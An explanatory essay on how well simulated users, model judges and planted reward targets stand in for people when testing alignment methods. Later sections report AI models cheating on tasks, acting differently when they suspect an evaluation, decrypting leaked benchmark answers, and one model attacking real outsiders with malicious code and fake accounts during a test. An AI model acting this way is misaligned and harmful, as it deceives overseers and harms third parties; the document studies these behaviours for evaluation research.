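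More recent studies simulate users who hold whole conversations. *SimulatorArena* (2025) covers maths tutoring and document writing. Its best simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, and their ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments. *EIBench* (2026) tested how well models handle emotional conversations, using two simulated users built on models from different companies. The two simulated users' rankings of the tested models had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking.

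Agreement between simulators is a poor substitute for a check with people. In *EIBench*, the two models that came first and second with people had ranked in the middle with both simulators. Sampled dialogues suggest that people gave more weight than the simulators did to how a model positions itself. Gemini, for instance, often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together". The simulators' overall ranking was roughly right, but a developer using it to choose among the top few models might have picked the wrong one.

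### When more training starts to hurt

Dubois and colleagues also compared how far training could go before people or simulated judges liked the results less. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. The noisy simulated annotators produced the same pattern. A single GPT-4 annotator did not, and with it best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, contrary to the results with people.

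This was not because GPT-4 had poor judgment, since it agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). But it was far more consistent than people. A further label differed from the majority of three labels by the same kind of annotator 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulated annotators and only 10% for GPT-4. Someone choosing a labeller by its agreement with people would have missed this difference.

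They suggest that inconsistent labels cause overoptimization by making the reward model worse. Random reversals alone seemed to produce the effect, though it was strongest when they were combined with the 13 different annotators. This fits the experiments by Coste and colleagues, where wrong labels made overoptimization with best-of-n easier to see. But Gao and colleagues saw the decline with noiseless labels, so noise isn't always necessary. Noise may only make the peak come early enough for an ordinary experiment to reach it.

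The noise that made the simulator realistic also made its labels poor training data. When people judged the results, a model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the 44% won by the model it started from. Training on labels from the single GPT-4 annotator gave 50%, and training on human labels gave 55%. The consistent GPT-4 annotator is therefore the better choice for producing a good model, but the noisy annotators are better for predicting how training will behave with human labels.

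### Scores that depend on the stand-in

In *AlpacaFarm*, simulated and human win rates differed by up to 9 percentage points, in both directions. Training on a model's labels instead of human ones also hurts more on some tasks than on others. In *RLTHF* (2025), models trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 49.2% on a dialogue dataset, compared with 55.7% for human labels. On a summarization dataset, the rates were 59.2% and 60.2%. When people corrected GPT-4o's labels for the 6% to 7% of the data where it mattered most, the resulting models did better on both datasets than those trained on human labels alone. Part of the advantage may come from removing errors in the original human labels.

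A stand-in for a particular person is harder to build than one for a group. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a language model some of a buyer's choices and comments and tested whether it could predict the buyer's other choices. The model was right 61.6% of the time, which the paper describes as too low to replace human evaluation.

Simulated users can also make a task too easy. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, one language model plays the customer and a program checks whether the agent has left the shop's or airline's database in the correct state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customers in 165 of these tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators,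 up to 77.8%. The simulators tended to volunteer all the details at once and to stay polite when something went wrong. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as the customer.

Instructing a simulator to behave more like real customers did not solve this. In a small trial, the instructions made some features of its behaviour more human but made it less similar to people overall.

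Simulation can also underestimate the agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark, three at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Chance probably explains some of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, because an agent that completes a task one time in five will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

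Across the six levels, success averaged 45.2% with these participants and, by design, 50% in simulation. These averages are much closer than the results at each level because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The simulator's average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Replacing the model that played the customer could change the agent's score by almost 9 points, which is as large as many reported improvements.

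The planted target was a poor guide to what the customers thought. Of the conversations that failed the database check, people judged 70.6% to be successful. Of those that passed, they judged 33% to be failures or only partly successful. The people were not necessarily right each time. A customer may not notice that the agent has refunded the wrong item, and later audits found mistakes in the benchmark's tasks. Still, an agent trained to pass the check would not necessarily satisfy customers. Zhou and colleagues tested people with only one agent, so nobody knows whether the ranking of agents would have changed.

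A planted test differs from real use in more than the feedback, and the label-correction method from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* showed no clear benefit in production.

### Debate with people and models as judges

Oversight experiments need a stand-in for a human decision-maker, but people and models can respond differently to the same arguments. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared people and models as judges of debates about ten scientific and technological developments. Each question had a true and a false answer. For example, one question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one for each answer, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose an answer before and after the debate.

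The study had 507 human participants across five versions of the experiment. By design, about half began with a correct general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, so a debate could correct people or mislead them. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which only one copy argued, did not help, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The percentages for debate are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 afterward. The final figure therefore has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so these judges may not have ended up better than guessing. They also started unusually low, and if many were guessing, guessing again would have brought their score closer to 50% even if the debate had no effect. However, two other groups who read debates before discussing them also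 improved, from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests, but the three improvements average about 10 points.

Language models as judges had no such consistent improvement:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
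| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than people. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing the models to hold a true or a false general belief, which brought most of them close to 50% before the debate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 points, while GPT-5.2 no longer gained significantly and Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't. But an instructed belief may not work like a real one. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if they had strong enough reasons, so a model might have kept its answer only because it was following the instruction.

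Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack and less when it has to change their minds. This would explain why debate helped model judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the judges could not read the story under discussion.

Adding judges also had different effects for humans and models. When the researchers combined the human judges' answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which is not a significant change, and panels of seven did no better. Copies of one model probably share too many errors for a vote to remove them.

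A researcher who had tested debate with only Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge might have concluded that it doesn't work, while one who had used GPT-5.2 would have been encouraged. Neither result would have reliably predicted the results with human judges. Using several models would at least show how much depends on the choice of judge. Supporting a claim about human oversight requires some human judges, preferably ones who know as little about the questions as the eventual supervisors will.

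Sometimes, however, a model judge is the actual supervisor rather than a stand-in for a person. If a developer plans to train a system on a model's verdicts, as in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the model's mistakes are what matter, and a test with people would be less realistic.

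## What success on a planted target says about human values

Suppose a method has recovered a planted reward, and its developers conclude that it would also recover what people value. Their conclusion depends on four premises:

1. People's values form a target definite enough to recover.
2. People's feedback reflects that target in the way the method assumes.
3. The real target is no harder to learn than the planted one.
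4. The model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

When experimenters write both the target and the labeller, they guarantee that a target exists and that the labels reflect it. A method's success on such a task therefore can't show that people have such a target or that their labels reflect it.

### Is there a definite target?

A planted reward gives every outcome a number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's values don't come in this form. They accept that such numbers are a compact and useful summary, but consider them at best an approximation of what a person prefers.

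Some options cannot be ranked. In one example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference between the two without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a free plane ticket would make moving the better choice, but for many people it would not.

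No set of scores can represent this attitude. Moving with the ticket has to score higher than moving without it, so staying can't have the same score as both. Staying must score higher or lower than at least one of them, but the person doesn't consider it better or worse than either. A labeller who has to choose will still mark one option as better, and the reward model will learn a preference the labeller doesn't have.

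Other values depend on history. A reward function that scores one step at a time can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, which they weigh differently in different contexts. They conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a single scale. For a general assistant, they would replace the target with standards for its role that the people it affects agree on.

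Developers could avoid these difficulties by defining the target as whatever raters approve of, but the target would then include the raters' errors of judgment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, people rated answers that language models had written with varying assertiveness, and the assertiveness distorted how many factual errors they perceived. Preference scores covered the important kinds of error fairly well overall but gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model disproportionately more assertive. A method that recovered such ratings perfectly would train a model to sound certain, which is probably not what the raters value.

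An approximate target may still be good enough. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 Atari paper, thinks one has been good enough so far in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He expects this to work for driving but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed approximate objective tends to cause a catastrophe, but that limiting its capability by the right amount prevents this and produces valuable results. In their example, an agent that maintains a power grid's software would struggle to get a single code change accepted if it acted at random, so it could do little damage. Only a competent agent could exploit the gap between its objective and what the designers want. A method may therefore pass a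 planted test partly because the model in the test is too weak to find the flaws in what it has learned.

### Two groups and one set of labels

Feedback can misrepresent people even when they all have definite preferences and label honestly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. A common case is the labeller's identity. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary reward modelling with unlimited labels and pairs drawn uniformly at random ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

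Suppose 55% of labellers prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 45% prefer B to C and C to A. Developers pool all the comparisons and fit Bradley-Terry scores to them.

| Comparison | Labels for the first option | Rate that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

On average, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% and C wins 22.5%, so the learned reward ranks B first, A second and C last. Neither group holds this ranking, and most labellers prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, and the win rate they predict for each pair is wrong by 18 percentage points. More labels would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply. Changing the mix of pairs could change the ranking, since A would come first if nearly all the comparisons were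 between A and B.

Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the larger group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 45% and C's would rise to 50%. A, the group's favourite, would then win with 55%.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about it takes 1 point of value from each of 80% of customers and gives each of the other 20% 50 points. The average gain is 9.2 points, but 80% of the labels favour answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. They also caution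 that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooling does not harm the ranking if the hidden context only adds independent random error of the same kind to each option's value. Bradley-Terry noise is error of this kind, so the usual noisy synthetic labeller is a special case where pooling is safe. A method's success with that labeller is therefore little evidence that it would work with a mixed group of people.

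Experimenters can plant hidden context too. In a small test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the options are numbers from 0 to 1, and each option's average value equals its number. An option below 0.8 always has that value. For options of 0.8 or more, a hidden coin flip either doubles the value or reduces it to zero. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count, under which an option worth 0.9 on average ties with one worth 0.4.

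Their method predicts a range of scores for each option, and it correctly gave wide ranges to the options that depended on the coin. They then applied it to real labels, half of which rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving one. When one version of the new method judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method can show developers where labels conflict, but they still have to decide whose preferences should count.

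### Telling a mistake from a wish

When experimenters plant errors in the labels, they know which labels are wrong. If a program reverses 10% of its answers, a learner that ignores those reversals has done the right thing. Nobody has established which of a real person's answers are errors.

Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must produce any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thinks the problem remains wide open. Asking the person questions would not help, because the table already contains every answer the person would give.

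If a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday, an assistant with the full table can predict the purchase perfectly. He may be wrong about the odds, in which case a good assistant would talk him out of it, or he may enjoy a weekend of daydreaming and know exactly what it costs. The assistant's predictions could be equally accurate in either case. Better prediction makes it better at imitating him, but to do better than he does, it has to know which of his choices are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair", and he doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

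Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion with their argument about planners and rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to avoid this conclusion by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption makes it implausible that anyone skilfully pursues the worst option, and it gives more weight to choices people make after long thought. It would help with the lottery ticket if the man kept buying it after careful reflection. But it is an assumption about people, and a test with a simulated person who satisfies it can't show whether real people do.

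This problem becomes serious when developers want the system to make decisions that no available expert could make. If they would be content with the work of a good human expert, imitation is mostly enough.

### When the model suspects a test

Unlike an Atari agent trained from scratch, a capable language model may have learned about many experiments from its training data. This matters when the model is the debater in an oversight test or the subject of an audit.

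The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

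The 96% figure means little without the rate in real use. If Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test just as often in real tasks, it could not use that suspicion to tell tests from real tasks. If tests and real tasks were equally common and it raised the possibility in only 5% of real tasks, its observations would carry at least 0.5 nats of information about whether it was in a test. At that level, the limit Santos-Grueiro derived no longer rules out any change in behaviour, however large.

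A model may also suspect a test and behave no differently. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in production. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a correct objective moved its success rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.
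- A user of the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line stated that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The rate of cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the author calls it very tentative.
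- Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Another LessWrong user, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

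This uncertainty makes progress hard to measure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges at AISI and counted how often they attacked outsiders unrelated to the task. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. But the later Anthropic models also considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

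### Does failure count for more than success?

Each premise describes a way in which a planted test may be easier than the real problem. This suggests that failing a test is more informative than passing it. A method that can't recover a simple target from plentiful, correctly modelled labels is unlikely to recover human values, but passing shows only that a method works in the easier case.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that 30% of proposed methods would work with real people. The last two columns give the chance that a method would work with real people, given its test result.

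| Kind of test | Good methods that pass | Bad methods that pass | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| Easy for bad methods, with a set-up that also trips up good ones | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard to pass for the wrong reasons | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

In the first row, a failure is much more informative than a pass. In the second, neither result is informative, because the set-up causes good methods to fail as often as bad ones.

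There is evidence that test set-ups cause failures. All six models studied by Hsu and Arnesen succeeded less often in the safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, whereas models that behave better when tested would be expected to succeed more often. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misidentified the evaluation's purpose. A model that misunderstands an artificial task may fail it without having the fault the task is meant to detect. Earlier experiments had similar problems. Simulated customers made some tasks impossible for an agent that often completed them with people, and some model judges did not benefit from debates that helped human judges.

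With a planted target, experimenters can answer this objection by changing one part of the set-up at a time to find what causes the failure. A failure that disappears when they reword the instructions is probably weak evidence about the method. But a failure should count against the method if it persists and comes from something that real applications share, such as a limited stock of labelled answers. Most of the failures described earlier, including overoptimization, are of this kind.

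A model's behaviour can matter even when the model believes its surroundings are fake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had no part in the evaluation. It submitted a malicious code change to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, while describing its targets as simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the situation with simulated tools, editing the summary of past work from which the model resumed its task. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, although it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers accept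 that simulation may exaggerate how often models misbehave, but they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence because a model can also wrongly conclude in real use that nothing is at stake.

So a failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass, but this is because most planted tests are easy. A pass on the kind of test in the third row of the table would be strong evidence. To build such a test, experimenters need to know how a bad method could pass it.

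### Fitting the test

Repeated attempts can let a worthless method pass. If 20 worthless variants of a method each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who publish only the variant that passed may not have been dishonest, and the same selection happens across a field when many groups work on one well-known benchmark. This selection happened faster with the automated researchers in the weak-to-strong experiments, because they could have their predictions scored as often as they liked.

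The answers can also leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of hard-to-find facts whose answers have reached the public web through papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model may come across them during the test. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model with web access may therefore find a planted target that the experimenters have published, even in encrypted form.

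Psychologists have long had to deal with tests that may not measure what they are supposed to. Nobody can check a questionnaire on anxiety or intelligence against known true values. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the name "construct validity" to the question of whether such a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks in 1959. Different tests of the same quality should agree, and a test should not agree too closely with measures of something else.

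Two checks can help show what success on a planted target measures. The first is to test a method against gold reward models from two different companies, which are different tests of the same quality. If the method does well on only one, its score probably reflects something peculiar to that model. The second is useful for audits, because an auditing tool may succeed by detecting traces of narrow training instead of a hidden objective. Experimenters could test for this by fine-tuning a control model on texts about the same subject without planting an objective. If the tool flags the control as often as the model with the planted objective, it is detecting the subject of the training texts.

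### Better tests

Using many targets makes a lucky pass less likely. If a method succeeds on all of 10 independently chosen targets, one can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 26% of such targets. With 50 targets, the figure drops to 6%. This holds only for targets of the same kind, and human values are not a random draw from reward functions that researchers wrote. Varying the targets in the ways that human values might differ from them would therefore help more than adding similar targets. For example, experimenters could plant two scoring rules that often conflict and give a method credit for reporting the conflict instead of picking a side. This would imitate a person who can't decide whether poverty or political freedom matters more.

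An independent team can choose the target and keep it secret, as in the audit by Marks and colleagues. The developers then cannot tune their method to the target or choose, perhaps without noticing, a labeller that follows the rule their method assumes. But an outside team with the same training and habits as the developers may plant the same kinds of target, and it has to keep the answers off the web.

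Researchers can use simulated labellers with realistic errors to test how a method handles feedback that reflects the target imperfectly. The errors should come from studies of people, such as the finding that people often judge clips by the quality of the decisions in them. The labellers should also include groups that want different things, since independent random mistakes are easier to handle. The limitation, which Christiano describes, is that whoever programs the labeller has already decided what counts as an error. The test can therefore show that a method handles errors as that person defined them, but not that the definition is right.

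Experimenters can measure how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by running the same task with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did. They can also set aside results they can't interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it was too aware of the simulation. In 89% of its runs on the 100 cybersecurity challenges, it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

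A final trial on unseen tasks, like the one Wen and colleagues ran on maths and code, is the best protection against tuning, provided that researchers run it once, after they have stopped changing the method. If they adjust the method after a poor result, the unseen tasks become part of its development. Unlike real use, a final trial still has planted answers. As a partial substitute, Hsu and Arnesen suggest finding production decisions that resemble those in the evaluation and comparing the success rates. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluation and production directly. The comparison works for questions that someone can settle by checking the record, such as whether an agent respected a restriction. It is much harder to apply to whether an answer served the person who asked for it.
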